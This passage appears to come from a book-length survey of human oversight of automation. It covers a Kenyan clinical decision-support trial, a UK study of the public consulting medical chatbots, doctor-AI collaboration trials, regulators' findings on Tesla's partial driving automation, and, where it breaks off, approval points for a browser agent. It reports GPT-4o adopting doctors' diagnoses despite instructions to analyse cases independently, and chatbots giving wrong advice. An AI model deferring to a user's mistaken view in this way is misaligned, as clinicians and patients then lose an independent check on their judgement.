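A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, works from what a person types, whereas screening software works from an image taken by a machine. A language model can help with almost any medical question, but the person may leave out an important fact when asking or overlook good advice when interpreting the answer. Two studies measured how much these problems matter, one with clinicians treating patients in Kenya and the other with members of the public in Britain.

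### A safety net in the patient's record

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's supervised internship. In February 2024, Penda added a button to its electronic records that sent the clinician's notes to a language model for feedback. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians used the button in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

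The next version, AI Consult, doesn't wait for a click. Whenever the clinician fills in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medication, and moves on, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The answer comes back in about three seconds, with a colour for severity:

| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick |
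| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A bell, which the clinician can open or ignore |
| Red | A safety-critical problem | A pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing |

AI Consult is a critic, like the blood-bank program. Only its red alerts reach the "interrupting" step on the scale of assertiveness, and the clinician can acknowledge a red alert without changing anything.

Penda changed many details after testing them with clinicians. The model originally checked the record when the patient left for the pharmacy or the laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the next steps to the patient, and taking them back was awkward. Early versions also produced too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history, so Penda made that threshold more lenient but kept red for missing vital signs. It added the green tick because clinicians who saw nothing kept waiting in case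 an alert was coming.

### Fewer errors in the notes

From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, though their two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The error rates in this table are calculated from the reductions that Korom and colleagues report for March and April.

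| Part of the visit | Visits with an error, without AI | With AI | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Tests ordered | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

The doctors judged written notes, not the visits, so they could count it as an error if a clinician asked about allergies but didn't write down the answer. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement, especially in history-taking, may be due to better record-keeping. They also spent longer with each patient, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 for those without it.

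When two doctors rated the same visit, they agreed only somewhat more often than chance about whether it contained an error, so the absolute error rates are unreliable. The comparison between groups is less affected, because raters who don't know which group a visit came from have no obvious reason to favour one.

OpenAI paid for the study, helped to analyse it and selected the doctors who did the rating. Seven of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI and ten for Penda. Random assignment and blind rating limit how much these interests could have affected the result, but a company's study of its own model still needs independent confirmation.

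The colours gave useful information about errors in diagnosis and treatment, but not about whether the clinician had ordered the right tests. Raters found a diagnostic error in 46% of the visits that ended with a red rating for diagnosis, 35% of those that ended yellow and 21% of those that ended green. For treatment, the figures were 68%, 54% and 34%.

So a green tick is much weaker reassurance than it looks. Penda added it to show that the system was working, but a busy clinician could easily think it means the treatment is right. In a third of the cases with a green tick, the raters disagreed that it was. A neutral label such as "check finished" might be safer.

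### The part that coaching played

During the first month, the tool had little effect on diagnosis and treatment. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the model's last check of some part of the record was still red. The model also checked the records of clinicians without the tool, but did not show them the alerts, so Penda could compare the two groups. The rate began at 35% to 40% in both, so clinicians with the tool were often not seeing the alerts or not acting on them.

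Penda then began coaching. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained how they used the tool, and managers discussed real cases in which an alert had helped. Each clinician also saw their own left-in-red rate and how it compared with everyone else's. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at 40% among the others. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month, which could easily have been chance, to 13%. The reduction in diagnostic errors grew from 6% to 16%.

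Korom and colleagues treat this as evidence that coaching helped, and it probably did. But Penda also made the software faster and adjusted its thresholds during the first month, when red alerts did not appear reliably. The study can't separate the effects of these changes from those of the coaching.

Ranking clinicians by how many alerts they clear risks rewarding them for rewording the note or obeying bad advice, because either can clear an alert just as better treatment can. The raters found fewer errors overall, so clinicians weren't just rewording their notes, but a hospital that copies this scheme should also check how often its staff reject bad alerts.

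Clinicians with AI Consult also began to trigger fewer alerts. The share of visits whose first check was red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45% to 50% in the other group. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians were learning from the tool, the opposite of the loss of skill that people fear from colonoscopy software. The clinicians may instead have learned to write notes that the model was less likely to flag. Rating their work during a few weeks without the tool would help distinguish between these explanations.

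### Whether patients did better

A larger question is whether fewer documented errors meant healthier patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial, tested an almost identical version of the tool. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

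The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Its main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it.

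The trial found no clear effect on patients. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Before adjustment, failure was more common with the tool. The direction probably changed because the clinics were unevenly represented, with one supplying 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the control group.

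The trial's result is consistent with the earlier study. If AI Consult prevents treatment errors in 72 of every 1,000 visits, as the 2025 figures imply, and one in 50 of those errors would lead to a treatment failure within two weeks, the tool would prevent between one and two failures per 1,000 patients. The trial was designed to detect a reduction from 20 failures per 1,000 to 10, so it would almost certainly have missed an effect that small.

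Some benefits may also take longer than 14 days to appear. A clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her find a possible heart defect, which a specialist confirmed, in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. One story can't show how often this happens, but a child with an undiagnosed heart defect might have seemed well 14 days later and been counted as a success.

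The trial's results on the clinicians' work were better. An independent panel of Kenyan family doctors reviewed 2,000 visits. With AI Consult, the odds of a higher rating were about 70% higher for the diagnosis and also for the treatment plan. This supports the earlier finding, although the panel was again judging notes.

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated 92% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the clinician's choice was justified only 28% of the time. Under-reliance was the more common problem here. This trial added no incentives to use the tool, which is another reason to think the coaching in 2025 mattered.

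### Members of the public and three chatbots

A clinical officer knows which symptoms to write down and can judge the advice that comes back, but most patients can't do either. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Nature Medicine, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested how well ordinary people use a chatbot for medical advice.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. The researchers asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine being the patient. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. They used one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), except for the control group, who used whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went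 straight to a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a person | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Person names one in the final answer | At most 34.5% | At most 34.5% | At most 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
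| Person chooses the right level of care | At most 44.2% | At most 44.2% | At most 44.2% |

The control group did about as well as the chatbot users at choosing the level of care, and 43% of all such answers in the study were right. The control group was better at naming relevant conditions. Its odds of doing so were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies a success rate of up to about 48%.

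The gap between 95% and 34.5% probably exaggerates how much accuracy was lost when people used the models. An answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, with no penalty for wrong ones, so a model that lists many conditions has an advantage over a person who names one or two. The gap was smaller for the level of care, which allowed only one answer, but GPT-4o alone still scored at least 20 points higher than people using it.

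In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji responds to this and other research by advising patients not to use public chatbots for diagnosis or for deciding how urgently they need care. The experiment only partly supports this advice. Most people who used these chatbots chose the wrong level of care, but they did about as well as people who searched the web, most of whom also chose wrongly.

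### Where the information went missing

The table shows that, on average, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when they had the whole scenario, but in only 69% of conversations. The rate was at least another 34 percentage points lower in people's final answers.

The earlier loss happened partly because people left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the person added more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

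A small omission could change the advice. Two participants described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in this scenario came from bleeding around the brain. Only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to get emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

The models also made mistakes. In one conversation, the model recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and then gave the Australian emergency number to someone in Britain. In two others, the model began with a correct suggestion but added wrong ones as the person gave more details.

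Even when a model named the right condition, people often failed to pick it out. Models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 39% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked suggestions at random. A doctor who hears "migraine, meningitis or tension headache" knows to rule out meningitis immediately, but most patients don't know which of the three is urgent.

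### Why exams and simulated patients missed the problem

Companies often test medical models on exam questions. Bean and colleagues took 236 questions about the conditions in their study's scenarios from MedQA, a set based on medical licensing exams. The models usually reached the 60% needed to pass. But in several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of the people using that model got the matching scenario right.

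A medical exam question already contains the relevant facts in medical language. A member of the public asking a model about a headache has to realise that its sudden start is worth mentioning. The exam also ends when the model chooses an answer, so it doesn't test whether people understand the answer or act on it.

The researchers then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which played the patient and asked one of the three models for help. These simulated patients chose the right level of care 57% of the time and named a relevant condition 61% of the time, doing better than the human participants on both measures.

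The simulated patients were also far too consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients got the level of care right or all ten got it wrong. Real people given the same scenario varied much more. A scenario's difficulty for simulated patients was only weakly related to its difficulty for real people, and for naming conditions the two were unrelated. A company relying on a test like this could therefore misjudge which problems to fix and how serious they are.

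All three models date from 2024, and current ones are much more capable. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical exams but don't know whether the people using them would do better too. A newer model might ask more useful questions or explain its advice more clearly, which could reduce both losses. The 34.5% figure is a poor guide to today's chatbots, but a company that wants a current figure would still have to test its model with real people.

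The participants also only imagined their symptoms. Someone with a real headache can notice new details and has a much stronger reason to keep asking, but may be frightened or in too much pain to type.

### Doctor first or model first

Doctors can also miss some of the benefit a model could provide. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone. In a later trial on treatment decisions, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer.

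Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tried to improve on this by changing how doctors and the model worked together. They set up a version of GPT-4 to compare its diagnosis with the doctor's, point out where the two disagreed and criticise both. Seventy American doctors worked through written cases. Some saw the model's opinion before giving their own, and the others answered first and then revised.

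| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with their usual resources | 75% |
| Doctors who answered before seeing the AI's opinion | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's opinion before answering | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% (90% in the paper's abstract) |

Doctors did better with the AI, used either way, than with the usual resources. The 3-point difference between the two ways of using it could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that most affect a patient, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did about 9 points better, a statistically significant difference.

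The 75% comes from the same doctors' first answers, before they consulted the model. They then had both the model's help and a second look at each case, so the model may not account for all of their improvement. After they consulted it, their score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

This result seems to be evidence against having people answer first, which reduced over-reliance in other experiments. But the trial's results don't include separate scores for the cases the AI got wrong, where answering first should help most.

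The model also didn't reliably analyse cases independently of the doctor's answers. Doctors pasted the case and their own answers into the model together, and it was instructed to analyse the case before considering those answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it worked without seeing the doctor's answers.

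The doctor had kept the AI from influencing their judgment, but their judgment could still influence the AI's. The veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* didn't have this problem, because their software analysed the X-ray without access to their opinions. Telling a language model to ignore the doctor's view may not be enough to prevent it.

Engineers could fix this by having the software send the model only the case, save its answer, and then show it the doctor's opinion in a separate step for comparison. The doctor would still answer first, and the two initial opinions would be independent. Everett and colleagues didn't test this, but it would take little work to build and doesn't depend on the model following an instruction.

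### Questions, doubt and disagreement

Much of the advice to designers concerns the screen or the order of work. Designers can also influence how a language model conducts a conversation, and these studies suggest three behaviors that would help.

The model should ask for missing facts that could change its advice. Asking whether the headache started suddenly might have sent both participants to hospital. Bean and colleagues compare this to the interviews doctors conduct because patients don't know which symptoms matter. They didn't compare models that ask more questions with models that ask fewer, so their study can't show how much asking more would help.

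AI Consult gives some indirect evidence, since many of its alerts about the patient's history point out missing information, and history-taking errors fell the most. Penda also found that clinicians couldn't act on every reasonable request for more history. A model for the public would probably have to choose its questions carefully too, or people would stop answering.

The model's answer should also make clear how uncertain the advice is and what the person should do as a result. One participant in the British study trusted the chatbot because it "seemed pretty confident". A list of three possible conditions expresses uncertainty, but people couldn't use the list to choose between the conditions. It would probably be more useful to say that the cause may be harmless, but that bleeding around the brain is possible, so the person should go to hospital now.

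Neither Bean and colleagues nor Everett and colleagues varied how the model expressed doubt. The best test result on this is for AI Consult's colours, which separated riskier diagnoses from safer ones but still put a green tick on many errors. Everett and colleagues noticed that their model sometimes gave different diagnoses for the same case. Software could run each case several times and warn the user when the answers differ, but this would miss any error the model makes every time.

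Stronger warnings could help chatbots miss fewer emergencies, but they could also send more people to hospital unnecessarily. In the British study, people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent their scenario was. Those with chatbots did not rate urgency significantly higher than the control group, so excessive caution wasn't the main problem, at least for those models.

Finally, the model shouldn't adopt a mistaken view because the user holds it. The clearest evidence on this is the overlap of 48% against 3%, although it comes from a small, unplanned analysis. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) examined the same influence in simulated consultations based on published hospital cases, using eight models from five developers. As its title indicates, a clinician's opinion can make the model's advice better or worse. Patients can also steer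 a model, as when some participants in the British study limited what it discussed by asking narrow questions, such as whether a symptom could be related to stress.

A model that never changed its advice when a clinician disagreed would be a nuisance, and sometimes a danger. One Kenyan clinician complained that AI Consult kept giving red ratings for injected medicine even after the notes explained that the patient was vomiting everything. That fact should have changed the advice. A doctor who writes only "I think this is migraine" may be drawing on something they saw in the patient, but that opinion alone gives the model nothing to check.

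Developers could test whether a model distinguishes a doctor's opinion from new evidence by running each case four times: with no opinion, with a correct opinion, with a wrong opinion, and with a new fact that should change the advice. The model should change its advice in response to the fact and keep a correct diagnosis when the doctor's opinion is wrong. This test needs no volunteers, so developers could repeat it for every new version. They would still need doctors to find out how they respond when the model disagrees, because the disagreement is useful only if the doctor reassesses the patient.

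## Partly automated driving and the driver's attention

A driver supervising a partly automated car often has only a few seconds to respond to a problem, whereas a clinician who doubts a chatbot's advice can stop and think about it. Partial driving automation combines adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows the car when the vehicle ahead slows, with lane centring, which steers the car towards the middle of the lane. The driver must watch the road the whole time and take over at once if the car makes a mistake or meets something it can't handle. Engineers call this Level 2 automation, on a scale from 0 to 5.

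The driver of a partly automated car has a role close to the standby role that Fitts and colleagues warned about, and it gets harder as the car becomes more reliable. Suppose somebody drives 250 hours a year with the automation on, and the car makes one dangerous mistake. The driver has to stay attentive for all 250 hours to be ready for those few seconds. On all the other trips, a glance at a phone does no harm, so the driver comes to believe that glancing is safe. At 65 miles per hour, a car travels nearly 480 feet during a five-second glance.

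### The safeguards and the reasons for them

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, has turned advice on this problem into a scored test. Its *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation Test Protocol and Rating Guidelines* (2024) gives each system demerits in seven categories.

| Safeguard | What earns a good rating | Most demerits |
|---|---|---|
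| Driver monitoring | The car detects lowered eyes, a lowered head and hands off the wheel | 30 |
| Attention reminders | Two kinds of alert, such as sound and light, within 10 seconds; a third kind, or slowing down, within 20 | 30 |
| Emergency procedure | The car starts slowing within 35 seconds, calls for help and locks the automation for the rest of the drive | 30 |
| Lane changes | The driver starts or confirms each one | 5 |
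| Restarting after a stop | The car waits for the driver after two minutes at a standstill, or if the driver may not be looking at the road | 5 |
| Cooperative steering | Lane centring stays on while the driver steers | 10 |
| Other safety features | The automation requires a seat belt, automatic emergency braking and lane departure protection | 50 |

The car should monitor the driver's eyes and hands separately because either alone can mislead. A driver can hold the wheel while reading a message, or watch the road with both hands full. IIHS engineers test the monitoring by covering the camera with foil, draping cheesecloth over the driver's face and holding a foam block the size of a phone. Drivers seem willing to tolerate monitoring. In a survey described in IIHS's *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation*, they widely accepted several kinds.

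Alerts need to escalate because a driver looking at a phone may miss a message on the dashboard. According to IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024), a driver who still doesn't respond is either in distress or misusing the system. Switching the automation off at that point would leave nobody driving, so the car has to keep steering while it slows down.

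The rule on lane changes is meant to keep the driver involved in decisions. The same survey found that drivers overwhelmingly preferred to start lane changes themselves, which shows that the rule is acceptable to them but not that it prevents crashes. The restart rule addresses the similar risk that a driver stuck in traffic has looked away and somebody has stepped in front of the car. The rating guidelines cite no study for the two-minute limit or the 10-, 20- and 35-second limits on alerts, so these look like expert judgments.

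Cooperative steering has more direct support. If lane centring switches off whenever the driver turns the wheel, drivers learn to leave the wheel alone. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports that drivers whose systems allow some manual steering are more inclined to take an active role. But that study compared drivers of different vehicles, who may have differed in other ways.

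### The first round of ratings

IIHS published its first ratings in March 2024. It rated one of 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. The table lists six of the systems, with demerits calculated from the category ratings in IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards*. A total of 0 to 9 demerits is good, 10 to 29 acceptable, 30 to 49 marginal, and anything higher poor.

| System | Monitoring | Reminders | Emergency | Lane changes, restarting and steering | Safety features | Total |
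|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexus Teammate | 15 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 21 |
| GM Super Cruise | 30 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 46 |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist 2.0 | 30 | 5 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Ford BlueCruise | 5 | 0 | 15 | 3 | 50 | 73 |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving (Beta) | 30 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 50 | 110 |
| Tesla Autopilot | 30 | 30 | 5 | 15 | 50 | 130 |

The overall rating doesn't reliably show how well a car keeps its driver attentive. Ford's two systems had the best monitoring of the 14 systems and good reminders, but a poor result on seat belts and emergency braking is enough to make the overall rating poor. Those features matter because they protect people whether or not the driver is paying attention, but a buyer worried about attention should still read the separate ratings for monitoring and reminders.

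IIHS expected rapid improvement, because in each category at least one system did well and some fixes needed only a software update. It doesn't seem to have published another round of safeguard ratings. Its table still listed the same 14 systems in January 2026, and it announced no new ones between May and October that year.

The test also leaves out some of the conditions in which monitoring is hardest. Engineers run it in daylight on straight roads, and the driver can't wear sunglasses when the test involves eye tracking. More importantly, it measures whether the car gives an alert, but an ordinary driver might respond to the alert without paying any more attention.

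### Drivers learn what the alerts require

IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a month-long study of Volvo's Pilot Assist. Some drivers were much more likely to check their phones, eat or do other things with their hands and eyes when the system was on than when they drove unassisted. Some of them did so while still meeting the system's attention requirements. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, compared this to training, in that drivers will learn to nudge the steering wheel if the car counts a nudge as attention.

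Pilot Assist had poor ratings for monitoring and reminders, so the study provides little evidence of how drivers would adapt to a better system. Drivers may also have turned it on because they wanted to eat or use their phones. But the finding exposes a weakness in any safeguard of this kind. The car can only measure signs of attention, which drivers can show while distracted. An eye-tracking camera is harder to get around than a sensor in the wheel, but a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else.

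### What investigators found about Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot combined adaptive cruise control with a lane-centring feature called Autosteer. In August 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, began investigating why Teslas using Autopilot kept hitting stopped emergency vehicles.

By 2022, NHTSA had analysed 16 crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot at emergency and roadworks scenes. In the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. In the 11 crashes with enough data, no driver took evasive action between two and five seconds before impact. On average, Autopilot disengaged less than a second before impact, too late for the driver to take over.

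The investigation grew to cover 956 crashes. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sets aside 489 of them, because the data were inadequate, another driver was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was unrelated. The other 467 fell into three groups:

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The Tesla hit something in its path that an attentive driver had time to respond to | 211 |
| The Tesla left the road where grip was poor, for example in the wet | 145 |
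| The driver switched off Autosteer by accident and the Tesla left the road | 111 |

In the last group of crashes, the driver moved the wheel enough to cancel Autosteer, but the cruise control stayed on. The car kept its speed, so the driver might not notice that it had stopped steering. Of 55 such crashes analysed in detail, 43 happened within five seconds of the override. This design breaks the guideline on making modes clear, and the crashes are a stronger reason for the cooperative-steering rule than the study of drivers' habits is. NHTSA noted that the other companies' systems it tested suspended lane centring when the driver steered, then resumed it automatically.

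Thirteen of the frontal crashes were fatal, killing 14 people. For 109 of the frontal crashes, NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. This was at least five seconds in 59 crashes and at least ten in 19. Among 135 crashes with data on braking, 82% of the drivers braked in the last second or not at all. In Virginia in July 2023, for example, a Tesla at highway speed hit the side of a lorry turning across its path. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the lorry in time to avoid it.

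These drivers had satisfied Autopilot's checks on their attention. NHTSA's explanation is that Tesla had combined weak checks with a system that did a lot of the driving and was easy to turn on. The agency also criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver isn't in control.

The same figures are a reason not to rely on alerts alone. In 90 of the 109 crashes, the hazard was visible for less than ten seconds. A driver who looked away just as the hazard appeared could have crashed before even a top-rated system was required to give its full alert.

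NHTSA's investigation established that a particular kind of avoidable crash kept happening and that the checks on drivers weren't preventing it. The investigation can't show whether Autopilot caused more crashes than it prevented, because NHTSA examined crashes, not the occasions when Autopilot or an attentive driver avoided one. People driving without automation also hit things they had time to see.

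### The recall and the review of it

In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly every one it had sold in the United States with Autopilot. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, Tesla did not agree with the regulator's analysis but carried out the recall voluntarily. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five changes, which Tesla delivered as a software update:

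- Drivers could choose to start Autopilot with one pull of the lever instead of two. With this setting, overriding the steering also turned off the cruise control, so the car slowed noticeably.
- Away from motorways, the car checked attention more strictly as it approached traffic lights and signs.
- It also checked more closely just after the driver turned Autopilot on.
- Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost Autopilot for a week.
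- On two models, the warnings became larger and moved closer to the driver's line of sight.

By the end of 2025, 98.8% of the cars had received the update, based on the counts in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is an excellent completion rate, but it only shows that Tesla delivered the fix.

In April 2024, NHTSA opened a review of whether the fix was adequate. It had already found 20 crashes in updated cars, including some in each of the three groups. With the cabin camera covered, its testers could find no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. The one-pull setting, the main remedy for accidental switch-offs, was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers who turned it on could turn it off again, even while driving.

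Judging the remedy from the 20 crashes requires knowing how far the updated cars had driven. If they had driven ten times as far as cars did before the update for the same number of such crashes, the remedy would look very successful. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for the miles driven each week with and without the update. Those figures could allow a comparison of the same cars on real roads before and after a change to the safeguards, which is missing for most of the guidelines discussed here. Even then, a lower crash rate might be due to drivers becoming more careful because of the publicity around the recall.

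Digital Trends' timeline, which runs to October 2026, records no end to the review.

### The position in late 2026

Tesla has since stopped offering Autopilot to new American buyers. Electrek's *Tesla cuts standard Autopilot, paywalls basic safety feature behind FSD subscription* (2026) reported the change in January for new Model 3 and Model Y orders. New cars come with adaptive cruise control, but lane centring requires a $99-a-month subscription to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. *Tesla discontinues the Autopilot feature on its US vehicles* (Ro, 2026) suggests that Tesla acted because California had threatened to suspend its licences for 30 days over misleading advertising.

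The headline's phrase "basic safety feature" is doubtful. IIHS has found no evidence that continuous lane centring, combined with cruise control, makes driving safer. It does consider lane departure prevention, which corrects a car that is drifting out of its lane, a proven safety feature.

FSD does much more of the driving, but the driver still has to watch the road at all times. Since 2024, Tesla has relied mainly on a camera that tracks the driver's face and eyes. Digital Trends reports that, according to Tesla's manual, this monitoring doesn't activate if something covers the camera, the light is poor, or sunglasses or a hat hide the eyes. In December 2025, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that drivers could text while using FSD, depending on the surrounding traffic. Texting at the wheel is illegal in nearly every state.

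In March 2026, NHTSA stepped up an investigation covering about 3.2 million cars with FSD. The agency is examining whether the software detects when glare, dust or something similar obscures the cameras' view, and whether it warns the driver. Jalaeian and colleagues imagined a very similar case, a self-driving car with mud on its sensors. A separate investigation concerns traffic violations by cars using FSD.

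On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through cones and flares on a closed motorway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving (FSD) on, but they have not confirmed that FSD was on. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified the three crashes from federal filings. The regulator publishes these filings with parts blacked out, which limits what outsiders can learn.

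### Nine times safer than whom?

Tesla claims that FSD is nine times safer than a human driver. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) gives the figures behind this, from Tesla's October 2026 report for North America:

| | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Teslas with FSD on | 6,006,200 |
| Teslas driven manually, with active safety features | 2,031,221 |
| Average US driver | 660,164 |

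Teslas using FSD go nine times as far between major collisions as the average driver's car, but only three times as far as Teslas without FSD. The rest of the difference has nothing to do with FSD, because Teslas without it already go about three times as far as the average driver's car, which may be older and lack emergency braking.

The remaining factor of three could come partly from where people use FSD. As an invented example, suppose FSD has no effect on safety, and cars crash once every 6 million miles on motorways and once every 1.5 million in towns. If 90% of the miles with FSD are on motorways, compared with 30% of the miles without it, cars using FSD will go about 2.4 times as far between crashes. Drivers may also turn FSD off in heavy rain or when they expect trouble. A fair comparison would match the roads, the weather and the drivers.

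Nobody independent has audited Tesla's crash figures. In its 2024 findings on Autopilot, NHTSA noted that Tesla learned mostly of crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and that only 18% of police-reported crashes involve airbags. Tesla's figures therefore leave out many crashes, though this may not change the ratio much because the gap affects cars with and without the automation. Tesla does count a crash against FSD if the software was on at any time in the last five seconds, so a crash still counts if the system hands over control just before impact.

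The comparison also measures joint performance rather than FSD alone, because a person was supposed to be supervising the car and correcting its mistakes on every one of those miles. We therefore can't infer from the figures how safe the software would be with a sleeping driver.

Independent evidence of a benefit is lacking. Harkey said in March 2024 that there was little evidence that partial automation makes driving safer, and the Institute's ratings page says there is none. This doesn't prove that it does harm. A modest effect in either direction could easily go unnoticed, because crashes are rare and it is hard to find out which cars had their automation on.

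### Better monitoring or a different division of work

IIHS and NHTSA both treat partial automation as something designers can make safer. NHTSA blamed the mismatch between weak checks on the driver's attention and a system that did much of the driving, which implies that stronger checks could be adequate. Millions of people already own these cars, and a software update can reach them much sooner than a new design, so it would be hard to argue against better monitoring in those cars.

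Better software could also make up for some loss of attention. Tesla says that version 15 of FSD, which it began releasing in November 2026, needs critical interventions 25 times less often, though it hasn't defined a critical intervention or said what the comparison is with. If the claim is true and the old version made 1,000 dangerous mistakes, the new version would make 40. If drivers caught 99% of the old version's mistakes, the other ten would cause crashes. The new version would lead to fewer crashes as long as drivers caught more than 75% of its mistakes. But drivers would also have 25 times fewer reminders that the car can fail, and no published figures show how far their attention would fall.

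The case against having drivers supervise partly automated cars rests on the older research. Bainbridge's argument that people can't keep watching a display where little happens applies to drivers too. An alert can bring their eyes back to the road without giving them time to understand what is happening there. On this view, designers shouldn't give drivers this job, even though better monitoring of their attention helps them do it.

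An alternative is to reverse the roles, as Fitts and colleagues suggested, so that the person drives and the machine monitors for mistakes. Emergency braking and lane departure prevention already work this way. Having to steer makes it harder for the driver to stop paying attention for long, and boredom doesn't affect the machine's monitoring. Drivers lose the convenience they buy partial automation for, but no other benefit of partial automation has good evidence behind it.

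The other alternative is to remove the driver's role. In July 2026, IIHS reported that the driverless cars of Waymo, a robotaxi company, had crash rates 68% lower than human drivers. It also called for a better way to track safety as the technology spreads. In September, Tesla began commercial use of its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, in Austin, Texas. On the same day, NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified that the car meets federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

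Waymo's result shows that a car doesn't always need a human supervisor, but other companies can safely remove theirs only if their software can handle everything the driver used to catch. If it can't, then on present evidence a new design is safer when the driver steers with the machine as a backup than when the machine steers and the driver watches. A company that sells partial automation anyway should test whether ordinary drivers notice a hazard after weeks of uneventful use, since testing whether the alerts go off on time doesn't measure that.

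## Software agents: approving, steering and checking their work

Someone using an AI agent can often make it wait, while a driver supervising a partly automated car has to deal with whatever the car does next. An agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, with little instruction between steps. Its designers can have it stop and ask before it spends money or deletes a file. The user therefore gets more chances to catch a mistake than the driver does, but there may be hundreds of these requests a day, and most will be trivial.

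Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that operates a browser, has several of these stopping points. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of buying museum tickets. The table uses an invented family who want to visit on Saturday.

| Moment | What the person can do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before the task | Limit the agent's tools and spending | The limits don't cover the mistake it makes |
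| Planning | Edit the steps, for example to require the museum's own website | Nobody knows yet that the museum is closed on Saturday |
| Questions | Give the children's ages | The agent assumes them and doesn't ask |
| During the work | Watch the browser and take over | The person is doing something else |
| Before payment | Approve or refuse | The request shows the price but not the date |
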